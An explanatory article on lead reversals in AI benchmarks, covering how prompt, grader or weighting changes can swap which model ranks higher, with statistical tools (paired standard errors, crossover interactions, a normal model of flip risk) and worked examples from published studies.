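# Lead reversal in comparative benchmarks: when an intervention changes which system ranks higher, and how to detect it

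## What a lead reversal is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems, most often by the percentage of questions a system gets right. Researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare systems. If system A scores 71.0% and system B scores 69.6%, A leads. A lead reversal occurs when the testers change how they run or score the benchmark and B comes out ahead. The change may be a new prompt, a larger computing budget or a different grader.

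A condition is a complete setup for running and scoring the benchmark, including the prompt, budget, software and scoring method. An intervention is a deliberate change from one condition to another, applied equally to both systems. If the testers give only B a better prompt and B then wins, they have compared the systems under different conditions and learned little about reversals.

Statisticians studied the same pattern in clinical trials long before anyone ranked language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

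### Four scores and two gaps

A reversal involves two systems tested under two conditions, which gives four scores. In an invented benchmark of 500 questions, system A solves 355 at baseline and system B solves 348. The testers then replace the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question, and run both systems again. Now A solves 371 and B solves 380.

| | A | B | Gap (A minus B) |
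|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.0% | 69.6% | +1.4 points |
| New system prompt | 74.2% | 76.0% | −1.8 points |
| Change | +3.2 points | +6.4 points | −3.2 points |

The gap is A's score minus B's score under a given condition, in percentage points. It is positive with the old prompt and negative with the new one, and this change of sign is the reversal. Both systems improved with the new prompt, but B improved more.

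The differential response is the change in the gap, here −1.8 − 1.4 = −3.2 points. Subtracting B's gain from A's also gives 3.2 − 6.4 = −3.2. (A's own gain is also 3.2 points, but this is a coincidence.) A lead reverses only if the differential response favors the trailing system and is larger than the starting gap. A 3.2-point response reverses a lead of 1.4 points but would only reduce a lead of 10 to 6.8, so the probability of a reversal depends heavily on the size of the starting gap.

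Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, multiply the gap under one condition by the gap under the other and define a reversal as a negative product. In the 500-question example, the product is 1.4 × −1.8, or about −2.5. They ranked judges, which are language models that grade other systems' work, by the scores the judges gave to a shared set of outputs in eight prompt languages. GPT-4o's scores were 35.63 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11.25 points below them in Spanish, a product of about −401. The product is convenient for a formal definition, but judging how solid a reversal is requires both gaps, because gaps of +20 and −0.2 give the same product as gaps of +2 and −2.

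### How large a gap chance can produce

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the 500 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions the testers could have asked, and a system's true score as its average over that pool. A different draw would have given somewhat different scores and a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation.

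Both systems answer the same 500 questions, so the standard error of the gap depends on the questions that only one of them solves. At baseline, both systems solve 303 questions and both fail 100, and these 403 don't affect the gap. Of the other 97, A alone solves 52 and B alone solves 45, so A leads by 7. When two systems are this close, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of questions that only one solves. The square root of 97 is about 9.85 questions, or 1.97 percentage points.

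After the prompt change, A alone solves 40 questions and B alone solves 49, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of 89, about 9.4 questions or 1.89 points. Miller's general formula, which works for any kind of score, divides the variance of the per-question differences between A's and B's scores by the number of questions and takes the square root. It gives the same results, 1.97 points before the change and 1.89 after.

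Statisticians call this a paired standard error. An analyst who had only the two percentages and treated them as results from separate samples would get a standard error of 2.89 points at baseline, nearly 50% larger. Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both systems. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error of a single model's score roughly tripled once he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

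The z-value is the gap divided by its standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) offers a rough guide to interpreting it. If two systems were truly equal, z would be beyond 1 in either direction 32% of the time by chance, so a z of 1 is very weak evidence. It would be beyond 1.96, the conventional threshold, only 5% of the time, and beyond 5 less than once in a million. In the example, z is 0.71 at baseline and −0.95 afterwards, so neither gap amounts to even very weak evidence. The 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors to each side of the gap, both include zero. They run from −2.5 to +5.3 points at baseline and from −5.5 to +1.9 afterwards.

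So the example contains an observed reversal, meaning one in the measured scores. We can't tell from these numbers whether it is also a true reversal, meaning one that would remain with unlimited data. A formal sign test would require clear evidence that A leads in one condition and B leads in the other.

Real pairs can be even closer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a Mistral model with Llama-3-8B on the Winogrande benchmark. Only one of the two models answered correctly on 241 questions, which split 121 to 120. The lead is therefore one question, while the square-root rule gives a standard error of about 15. The paper's formula gives about 2.4 million as the number of questions needed to separate the models, a figure the paper advises reading simply as "far beyond resolution". Almost any intervention could swap the order of such a pair, and the order could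 also change without one.

### Crossover interactions and changes of size

Statisticians call a differential response an interaction. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) defines an interaction as present when separate effects do not simply add up. In the example, the new prompt raised A's score by 3.2 points. The same gain would have brought B to 72.8%, but B reached 76.0%, and the extra 3.2 points are the interaction.

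An interaction can change the size of a gap or its sign. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) traces this distinction to Richard Peto's 1982 work on cancer trials. Peto called a difference in magnitude quantitative and a difference in direction qualitative. Three years later, Gail and Simon introduced the names non-crossover and crossover, along with a statistical test. By their definition, an interaction is a crossover if some groups of patients do better on one treatment and other groups do better on its rival. The same definition describes a lead reversal if systems replace treatments and conditions replace patient groups. Benchmark testers have an advantage over doctors because two AI systems can both answer every question, while a patient in such a trial usually receives only one of the treatments.

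A breast cancer trial analysed by Gail and Simon shows how much harder it is to establish a crossover than a change in the size of an effect. The trial compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus the drug tamoxifen. The textbook chapter *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* reworks the data for four groups of patients, divided by age and by a hormone-receptor measurement. The share of patients free of disease after three years was 16.3 points higher without tamoxifen in one group and 4.7 to 15.1 points higher with it in the other three, so the observed results cross over. Differences between groups at least this large would arise only about 1% of the time if the treatment effect were the same in all four (p = 0.0096). The evidence that the better treatment differed between groups was much weaker (p = 0.088).

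Researchers disagree about how much it matters when an effect changes size but not direction. Gail and Simon consider these non-crossover interactions usually less important in the clinic, because the better treatment stays the same for everyone. Boos and colleagues reply with a hypothetical drug that helps half of the patient groups and does nothing for the other half. A doctor would want to know this, even though no effect crosses over. Likewise, if a benchmark lead falls from 12 points to 1 under a realistic prompt, a buyer who would have paid more for the leading system may reconsider, although the order has not changed.

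Usage also varies when an effect disappears in one group without changing sign. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, call an interaction qualitative even if the treatment is merely ineffective in one group. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, distinguish an effect that vanishes from one that changes sign. Only a change of sign is a lead reversal, because neither system leads in a tie.

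The word "crossover" can mean a lead reversal or an intervention that helps one system and hurts another, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) uses the second meaning. In its eight-question study, a prompt that made models lock in their premises raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.21 on average and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. Such a result doesn't necessarily change which system leads. If A drops from 80% to 75% while B rises from 60% to 65%, A is still ahead. The lead can also change when an intervention helps both systems, as in the 500-question example.

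### Points, odds and weights

Which system an intervention helps more can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a new prompt raises A from 90% to 95% and B from 80% to 88%.

| Scale | A | B | Larger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 5 | 8 | B |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 40% | A |
| Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | 2.11 | 1.83 | A |

The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one. A's odds rise from 9 to 19, and B's from 4 to about 7.3. A's lead shrinks when measured in percentage points but grows when measured in odds. Both calculations are correct, and A stays ahead throughout.

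White and Elbourne encountered this problem in a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip trouble. Ultrasound cut the share of infants who later received treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors had strong suspicions, and from 32% to 28% when their suspicions were moderate. The effects did not differ significantly between the two groups when measured by the ratio of the percentages (p = 0.14), but they did when measured in percentage points or odds (p < 0.001). Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* that when a treatment has a real effect, equal effects on one scale imply unequal effects on at least one other. White and Elbourne therefore want researchers to choose the scale before they see the data. The same advice applies to a claim such as "the new prompt helped B more".

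A crossover in the overall scores does not depend on the scale, because any rescaling that preserves order keeps the same system ahead in each condition. In the 500-question example, the odds are 2.45 for A and 2.29 for B at baseline, and 2.88 for A and 3.17 for B afterwards, so the lead still passes from A to B. Berrington de González and Cox state the contrapositive: if some transformation of the scale can remove an interaction, the interaction cannot have involved a reversal.

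This protection applies only to overall scores. Transforming the marks on individual questions before averaging them can reverse the ranking. For example, where graders give partial credit, a system with marks of 5 and 5 has a higher average than one with marks of 9 and 0, but squaring each mark before averaging puts the second system ahead.

Changing the weights of the questions can also create or remove a reversal, even if every answer stays the same. Suppose that 50 of the 500 questions concern programming, and that at baseline they include 12 of the 52 questions that only A solves and 2 of the 45 that only B solves. Giving them zero weight leaves 40 questions that only A solves and 43 that only B solves, so B leads at baseline. If B also leads on the remaining questions after the change of prompt, there is no longer a reversal.

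*InterveneBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models design studies of cause and effect in social systems, tested how changing its grading weights affected the ranking of twelve models. It raised the weight of one criterion from 5 points to 15 and of another from 10 to 15. The top two models kept their places, but Gemini-2.5-Pro fell four ranks, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B each rose three.

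Kendall's tau summarizes such a reshuffle in one number. It is the number of pairs of systems that have the same order in both rankings, minus the number that have opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for fully reversed ones. Twelve models form 66 pairs. The reported rank changes imply that 9 pairs swapped and 57 did not, so tau is (57 − 9) / 66, or 0.73. With only two systems there is one pair, so a reversal changes tau from 1 to −1.

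*InterveneBench* describes its ranking as largely stable, which is fair for the list as a whole but little help in choosing between two models in the middle of it. GPT-OSS-120B overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro under the new weights, scoring 0.543 against 0.540. Across five runs of GPT-5.1 under unchanged conditions, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0126, about four times that lead.

### New answers or new marks

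Reweighting, correcting the answer key or switching to a different judge changes only how the systems' existing answers are scored. A new prompt, a larger token budget or a new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step) makes the systems produce new answers.

What a reversal can mean depends on whether the outputs are fixed or new. When they are fixed, the testers can trace every change in the gap to particular answers whose marks changed, and they can rescore the same outputs as often as they like. If a language model does the grading, its inconsistency adds some noise, but the systems being compared add none. When the outputs are new, part of the change may be due to chance, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Simply rerunning the baseline would also turn some right answers wrong and some wrong ones right. Such a rerun is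 a placebo change, and it shows how often the lead switches without any real intervention.

Some interventions do both at once. A new prompt may lead B to answer in full sentences when the grading software looks for a single letter. B then loses marks for correct answers, and testers can't tell why from the scores alone. If they saved the outputs, they can grade them again with a more tolerant method and see whether the reversal remains.

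### When the score stands for safety

Some benchmarks measure safety, for example by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. People tend to report the result as "A is safer than B" without mentioning the condition. If the 500 questions were harmful requests and a solved question meant a refusal, A would look safer under the baseline prompt and B under the new one. A company choosing between them would need to know which prompt is closer to its own.

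Comparisons of this kind can have regulatory consequences. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the general-purpose AI models that pose the widest risks, a developer need not publish a summary of its safety report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires independent evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot find qualified ones. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists comparable benchmark performance among the grounds for judging a model similarly safe. A developer that tested under a single condition could thus gain an exemption that it would not have received with another reasonable prompt. The Code's glossary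 suggests a remedy. It lists repeated runs under different conditions, with changes to individual parts such as the prompts, among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

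## Judging in advance how easily a lead can reverse

Suppose A leads B by g points, and an intervention changes A's score by a points and B's by b, either of which may be negative. The new gap is g + a − b, so B overtakes A only if b − a, the differential response in B's favor, is larger than g. Before the intervention, a tester knows g at least roughly but doesn't know a or b, so the risk of a reversal has to be judged from how large b − a is likely to be.

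### The safe margin

One cautious approach is to set an upper limit on how far the intervention can shift each system's score. If it can move A, the leader, by at most 3 points in either direction and B by at most 4, then in the worst case A loses 3 points and B gains 4. This shrinks the gap by 7 points, so a lead of more than 7 cannot reverse. In general, a lead is safe if it exceeds the sum of the two systems' largest possible shifts. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) prove this rule for the rescoring of fixed outputs in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*.

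The rule is strict because it allows for the two systems moving in opposite directions, which often doesn't happen. In the 500-question example, the new system prompt raised A's score by 3.2 points and B's by 6.4. If the limits were that size, the rule would require a lead of more than 9.6 points, although the gap changed by only 3.2. A tester with good reason to think the intervention cannot hurt A needs to consider only B's largest possible gain, so the lead would need to be more than 6.4 points.

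The limits are hard to establish because the largest shift in a few past trials is rarely the largest possible one. A margin based on those trials can help predict whether a lead will hold, but it can't guarantee it.

### The normal model

Most leads between competing systems are smaller than the safe margin, so testers need to estimate the probability of a reversal. A simple model treats b − a as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The mean is zero because the model assumes that the intervention favors neither leaders nor trailing systems in general. The chance of a reversal is then the probability that b − a exceeds g, which is 1 − Φ(g/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

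| Lead divided by s | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% |
| 2 | 2% |

The chance approaches 50% as the lead shrinks to nothing, and it can't go higher while the mean is zero.

To estimate s, testers can run several systems under both conditions, compute the standard deviation of their shifts, and multiply it by the square root of 2 (about 1.4). If the shifts are independent, this gives the standard deviation of the difference between two systems' shifts. A shift common to all the systems cancels out, so an intervention that raises every score by 10 points has an s of zero and leaves the ranking unchanged.

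### A measured value of s

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured s for a change of human raters. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison. The crowd's majority verdicts and the experts' produced identical rankings of the models.

In the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the crowdworkers and experts picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and again the ranking of six models did not change.

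An unchanged ranking may mean that the choice of raters hardly matters, or that no two models were close enough to swap. To tell which, Jha looked at how far the models' win rates moved. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation, s, of 2.6 points. With this s, a lead of 1.4 points has about a 30% chance of reversing, and a lead of 4.3 points about 5%. The closest pair on the MultiPref leaderboard, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping but did not swap.

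Six models give only a rough estimate of s. If their shifts follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 1.6 to 6.4 points. The chance of losing a lead could then be from 19% to 41% for a 1.4-point lead, and from 0.4% to 25% for a 4.3-point lead. The measured shifts also include some sampling noise, because each win rate comes from a limited number of comparisons. The 2.6-point estimate of s therefore describes the risk of an observed reversal better than the risk of a true one.

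### Longer leaderboards

The more models a leaderboard has, the more pairs can swap, and the closer the scores within those pairs tend to be. Jha kept s at 2.6 points, spread different numbers of models evenly over the range of win rates in MultiPref, and calculated the chance that a change of raters would change the rank of at least one model.

| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one moves |
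|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |
| 30 | 0.7 points | about 100% |
| 50 | 0.4 points | about 100% |

The normal model reproduces these figures. With ten models, each neighboring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. If the nine pairs swap independently, the chance that none swaps is 0.8⁹, or 13%, so at least one pair swaps about 87% of the time.

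The 28% figure for six models applies to an imaginary leaderboard with even gaps of 4 points, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. One real pair already had a 38% chance of swapping, so under the same statistical model the chance of any swap on the whole leaderboard can't be as low as 28%. Jha also resampled the actual comparisons, found that at least one model moved in 28.2% of the resamples, and took the match as support for extrapolating to longer leaderboards. The match looks like a coincidence, since the two calculations assume different gaps. The general pattern doesn't depend on the match, and Jha expects swaps to be more likely than the table shows on real leaderboards, where models cluster more tightly.

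These totals can mislead in the other direction when someone is comparing two particular systems. Even if some pair among 50 models is almost certain to swap, that is little evidence that a pair 10 points apart will.

### Flip risk in image captioning

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tested five programs that score how well a caption fits an image. They altered images or captions in ways that should not affect the score, such as turning the image upside down or calling the pictured bed "American" or "African". For 96.6% of the 480 pairs checked, most human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered versions.

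The team then estimated how often such a change would reverse the ranking of two captioning systems whose scores were 0.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. They drew two of their measured score shifts at random and counted a reversal if the second exceeded the first by more than 0.7 points.

| Change | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC | FLEUR | GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 36% | 37% | 27% | 25% | 23% |
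| Image upside down | 28% | 29% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Slight rotation | 18% | 19% | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Cultural adjective | 16% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Price adjective | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 7% |

These risks apply to a single image, because each draw is one image's shift, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as risks to a leaderboard. A leaderboard averages over many images, which cancels most of the variation. Under the normal model, a 36% chance at a gap of 0.7 points implies an s of about 1.95 points for one image. Averaged over 100 images with independent shifts, s would be about 0.2 points and the chance of a flip about 0.02%. Averaging would not remove a consistent preference for one system's style of caption, but the calculation can't detect such a preference because it draws both systems' shifts from the same pool.

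The paper also reports that for smaller gaps of 0.3 points the risk often exceeds 70%, which is impossible under its own formula. If two draws come from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be larger, so the second can exceed the first by a positive amount at most half the time. The table is still useful for comparing kinds of change. For every scoring program, moving the object carried the most risk and adding a price adjective carried the least.

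### When trailing systems gain more on average

Some interventions may favor weaker or stronger systems. If trailing systems gain m points more than leaders on average, the chance of a reversal becomes 1 − Φ((g − m)/s). With s = 2.6 and a lead of g = 1.4 points, m = 1 raises the chance from 30% to 44%, and m = −1 lowers it to 18%. If m is larger than the lead, a reversal is more likely than not.

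Many researchers expect m to be positive because they think strong models need less help. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists several studies in which stored skills gave weaker models larger relative gains, but it treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the studies differ in their software and in how they define a gain. In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026), a version of Gemini, the weakest of three models, gained 4.6 times as much from structured prompts as Claude did, averaged across three languages. In English alone, however, GPT-4o gained slightly more than Gemini.

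Other results go the opposite way. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. On the harder of two sets of assistant tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, excluding runs affected by a software defect. When those runs were counted as failures, the gaps were 14 and 10 points, and the still weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, at 20. This benchmark therefore does not reliably support the assumption that m is positive.

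The answer can even depend on how testers construct the baseline. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 29 models gained from a prompt to reason step by step. One baseline asked for the final answer alone, but many models reasoned anyway. For the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after a few words. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each extra point of baseline accuracy was associated with 0.320 points less gain under the first baseline and 0.343 points more under the second.

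Slopes like these change the expected gap in proportion to its size. A slope of −0.320 shrinks a 4.3-point lead to 2.9 points on average, and a slope of 0.343 widens it to 5.8. If s were 2.6, the chance of a reversal would be 13% with the first slope and 1.3% with the second. A slope alone can't reverse the average pair unless it is below −1, since the trailing system has to make up more than the whole gap.

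Chance errors can produce a negative slope where none exists. A model that scores low by chance in the baseline looks weaker than it is, and its later gain looks larger. Ariel and colleagues avoided this by measuring baseline accuracy and gain under different prompt templates. Testers who estimate m from a single baseline run will tend to find that weaker models gain more, even if they don't.

### How often leads swap by chance

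A lead can also reverse without any intervention. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1.4 points and the standard error of the gap is 1.97 points, as in the 500-question example. In a run on fresh questions, A scores higher with probability Φ(1.4/1.97), about 76%, and B scores higher with probability 24%. Two independent runs rank the systems differently with probability 2 × 0.76 × 0.24, or about 36%, because either system could be ahead in the first run.

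A reader can roughly estimate the chance of a swap from a published leaderboard, without question-by-question results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that on most benchmarks the standard error of the gap between two systems is close to that of a single system's score. For a system that solves a share p of N questions, the standard error of the score is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. A score of 71% on 500 questions gives 2.03 points, close to the 1.97 in the example.

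Reusing the same questions lowers this chance, but usually not by much. Part of the standard error comes from the choice of questions and part from randomness in the models' answers, and reuse removes only the disagreement due to the choice of questions. In the same paper's measurements, randomness in the answers usually contributed more. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the question part was typically less than half the size of the answer part. If it were exactly half in the 500-question example, two runs on the same questions would still disagree about 32% of the time, or about 25% if the two parts were equal.

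The choice of questions matters a great deal for a single model's score but little for a paired comparison. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran code models repeatedly on the same problems and found that persistent differences between the problems accounted for a median of 74% of the variance in a model's results. In a paired comparison, both models answer the same questions, so most of the effect of question difficulty cancels, but the randomness of the answers does not.

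When a language model grades answers, the grades can vary by chance even if the answers are fixed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade ten models' answers ten times each with randomness set to the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, changed about 5% of its verdicts from one run to another on two benchmarks. Its choice of top models never changed, but two Llama models in the middle of the ranking could swap places. The Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between two runs.

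### Why winners tend to fall back

Calculating the 36% requires knowing the true lead. In practice the tester has only a measured lead, which may be partly luck. If A's measured lead is 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.97 in each run, and nothing else is known about the pair, a new run has about a 31% chance of putting B ahead.

The risk of reversal is higher if the tester chose the pair because A scored higher. Selecting on score favors lucky systems as well as good ones. On the next run A's luck will be neutral on average, so its score tends to fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

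The size of the effect depends on how much the true gaps vary compared with the noise. Suppose the true gaps among the pairs a tester might have picked average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.97 points, the same as the standard error. On average, half of any measured lead is then luck, so a measured lead of 1.4 points implies an expected true lead of 0.7. The chance that a fresh run puts B ahead rises from 31% to about 39%, so such leads would appear to reverse that often even if the intervention had no effect on the gap.

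Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this decline on 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times, picked the top model on one half and scored it again on the other. On average, the top model scored 2.38 points lower on the second half, compared with 1.43 points lower for the second-place model. Selection alone would therefore have reduced a typical lead of first over second by about a point. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks as each half, which reduces the effect by a factor of about 1.4.

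On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, the team estimated that the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% was 0.90 points too high and the third-placed system's score of 78.8% was 0.60 points too high. Correcting the scores reduces the lead over third place from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points. The correction accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for luck in the systems' answers, which the team took as given.

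Testers can avoid the problem by choosing the pair from one set of runs, then measuring its baseline gap in another set and using that second figure to judge the risk of reversal. If the lead is smaller in the second set, the difference shows how much of it was luck.

### How ceilings squeeze gaps

No system can score above 100%, so leads shrink as scores approach the maximum. Suppose A's odds of solving a question are 1.5 times B's. If B scores 50%, A scores 60% and leads by 10 points. If B scores 94.1%, A scores 96% and leads by only 1.9 points. On 500 questions, the standard error also falls, from about 2.2 points to 0.9, but the lead falls faster. The 10-point lead is about 4.6 standard errors, and two fresh runs almost never produce different leaders. The 1.9-point lead is about 2.1 standard errors, and two fresh runs produce different leaders about 3% of the time.

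A ceiling also limits how much an intervention can raise scores. If A scores 98% and B 96%, A can gain at most 2 points and B at most 4. An intervention that helps both will tend to shrink the lead, which makes m positive when measured in points. But the ceiling alone can produce only a tie at 100%, because B can pass A only if A still misses some questions and B misses fewer.

In Ayyagari's reruns of MT-Bench, the average score was 9.58 out of 10, which left little room to separate good models. When two models' answers to the first turn of the conversation were compared, the leader changed across reruns in 5.4% of comparisons. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) proposes an index of how crowded the top scores are, which compares their spread with the standard error of their differences. The index can also be high on a hard benchmark if current models cluster at a low score.

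High scores don't always make the leader uncertain. On Tau2 Telecom, a customer service benchmark with 114 tasks, the top model scored 98.25%, yet Xu and colleagues found that it was the only model in the leading group. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score was lower, at 79.2%, but they could not separate the leaders from 11 other systems.

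## Which changes of prompt reorder models

Until about 2024, most benchmarks supplied one prompt template per task, and testers used it for every model. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on the template. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite the instructions for 25 language and reasoning tasks, removed the faulty rewrites by hand and kept about 4,400. They ran up to 16 open models on 100 questions per rewrite. The study also included 14 tasks with paraphrases written by people and a small test of OpenAI's models, bringing the total to 20 models.

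They measured how well the templates' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. With hundreds of templates, W nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings. (Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's tau, runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order.) W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On a task about homophones, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models under one instruction and the worst under another with the same meaning.

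Chance explains some of this disagreement. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and W does not separate this noise from the effect of wording. Mizrahi and colleagues also found that wording had a statistically significant effect on scores in 21 of the 25 tasks. But their test detects wordings that raise or lower scores across models, and a wording can do so without changing the models' order.

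In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and ranked 11 open models after each change. Some models moved by as many as eight places.

| Change to the test | Kendall's tau with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Small edits to the instruction | above 0.9 |
| Rare symbols in place of A, B, C and D | 0.73 |
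| Common symbols ($, &, #, @) in place of the letters | 0.69 |
| Answer choices shuffled (three subjects only) | 0.56 |
| Correct answer always D | 0.86 |
| Correct answer always B, or always C | 0.53 |
| Correct answer always A | 0.46 |

(The paper defines its statistic as tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The published scores for the fixed answer positions, however, reproduce the reported figures as ordinary tau, so the table treats them all that way.)

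The instruction edits were tiny, such as writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", and hardly affected the order of the models. Irrelevant or trivial worked examples also had little effect. Moving the answers had a much larger effect. When the correct answer was always at A, Llama-2-7B rose from 41.8% to 66.4%, while Llama-2-70B, which is ten times larger, fell from 65.4% to 56.5%. The larger model went from leading by 23.6 points to trailing by 9.9. With 14,042 questions, the standard error is well under a point, so chance cannot explain this reversal.

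Llama-2-7B favored the letter A and scored 23.4% when the correct answer was always D. No real benchmark puts every correct answer in the same position, so this condition is only a diagnostic. Shuffling the choices is a realistic change, and it moved Yi-6B from third place to ninth, although the test used only a few hundred questions.

### Large drops that leave the order alone

A prompt change can lower every score substantially but barely affect the ranking. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on benchmark questions that a language model had rewritten in two ways, by swapping words for synonyms and by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive. The questions came from MMLU, the reading benchmark SQuAD and AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions that a language model grades.

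| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Tau with synonyms | Tau with rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.7 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.4 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonyms lowered MMLU scores the most, but only about 3 of the 253 pairs of models changed order (tau = 0.98). Most of the stronger models lost between 8 and 10 points, so the gaps between them changed little. Scores were also widely spread, from 13% to 86%. On AMEGA, more than half of the models scored between 34 and 40 out of 50, so their order could change with much smaller shifts.

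GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-4.1-mini were one pair that swapped order on MMLU. GPT-OSS-20b led by 81.4% to 80.7% on the original questions and trailed by 71.8% to 72.4% after synonym substitution. The standard error of each gap is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the second gap is less than two standard errors from zero even with more than 15,000 questions.

The synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the name of Maslow's theory, so a model that has learned the theory could reasonably be less likely to choose the replacement. Some of the 7.7-point drop may therefore reflect harder questions rather than fragile models.

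*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of prompt change on eight benchmarks. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, where a case counts if any two of the six models swapped places. If the five neighboring pairs swapped independently, an 18% chance for each pair would produce the 63%.

Their results also allow an estimate of s, the standard deviation of the difference between two models' shifts, which determines the chance of a reversal under the normal model. The table uses each open model's worst drop within a group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

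| Kind of change | Average drop | s |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the question by GPT-4o | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 8.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 4.1 points | 7.8 points |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends | 11.3 points | 9.1 points |

Typos lowered every model's score by roughly the same amount, about 8 points, so a 2-point lead would have only about an 8% chance of reversing. With padding, which added five meaningless characters at each end of the prompt, the chance would be 41%. Padding also produced lower rank correlations. Without worked examples in the prompt, they were 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or blank lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation. Worked examples raised them to 0.73 for padding and about 0.95 for the other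 two changes.

The values of s are rough because they come from only six models, and a single model can strongly affect them. Without Llama-3.1-8B, s falls from 7.8 to 2.7 points for added material and from 9.1 to 6.3 points for padding. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so the shifts include some randomness in the answers.

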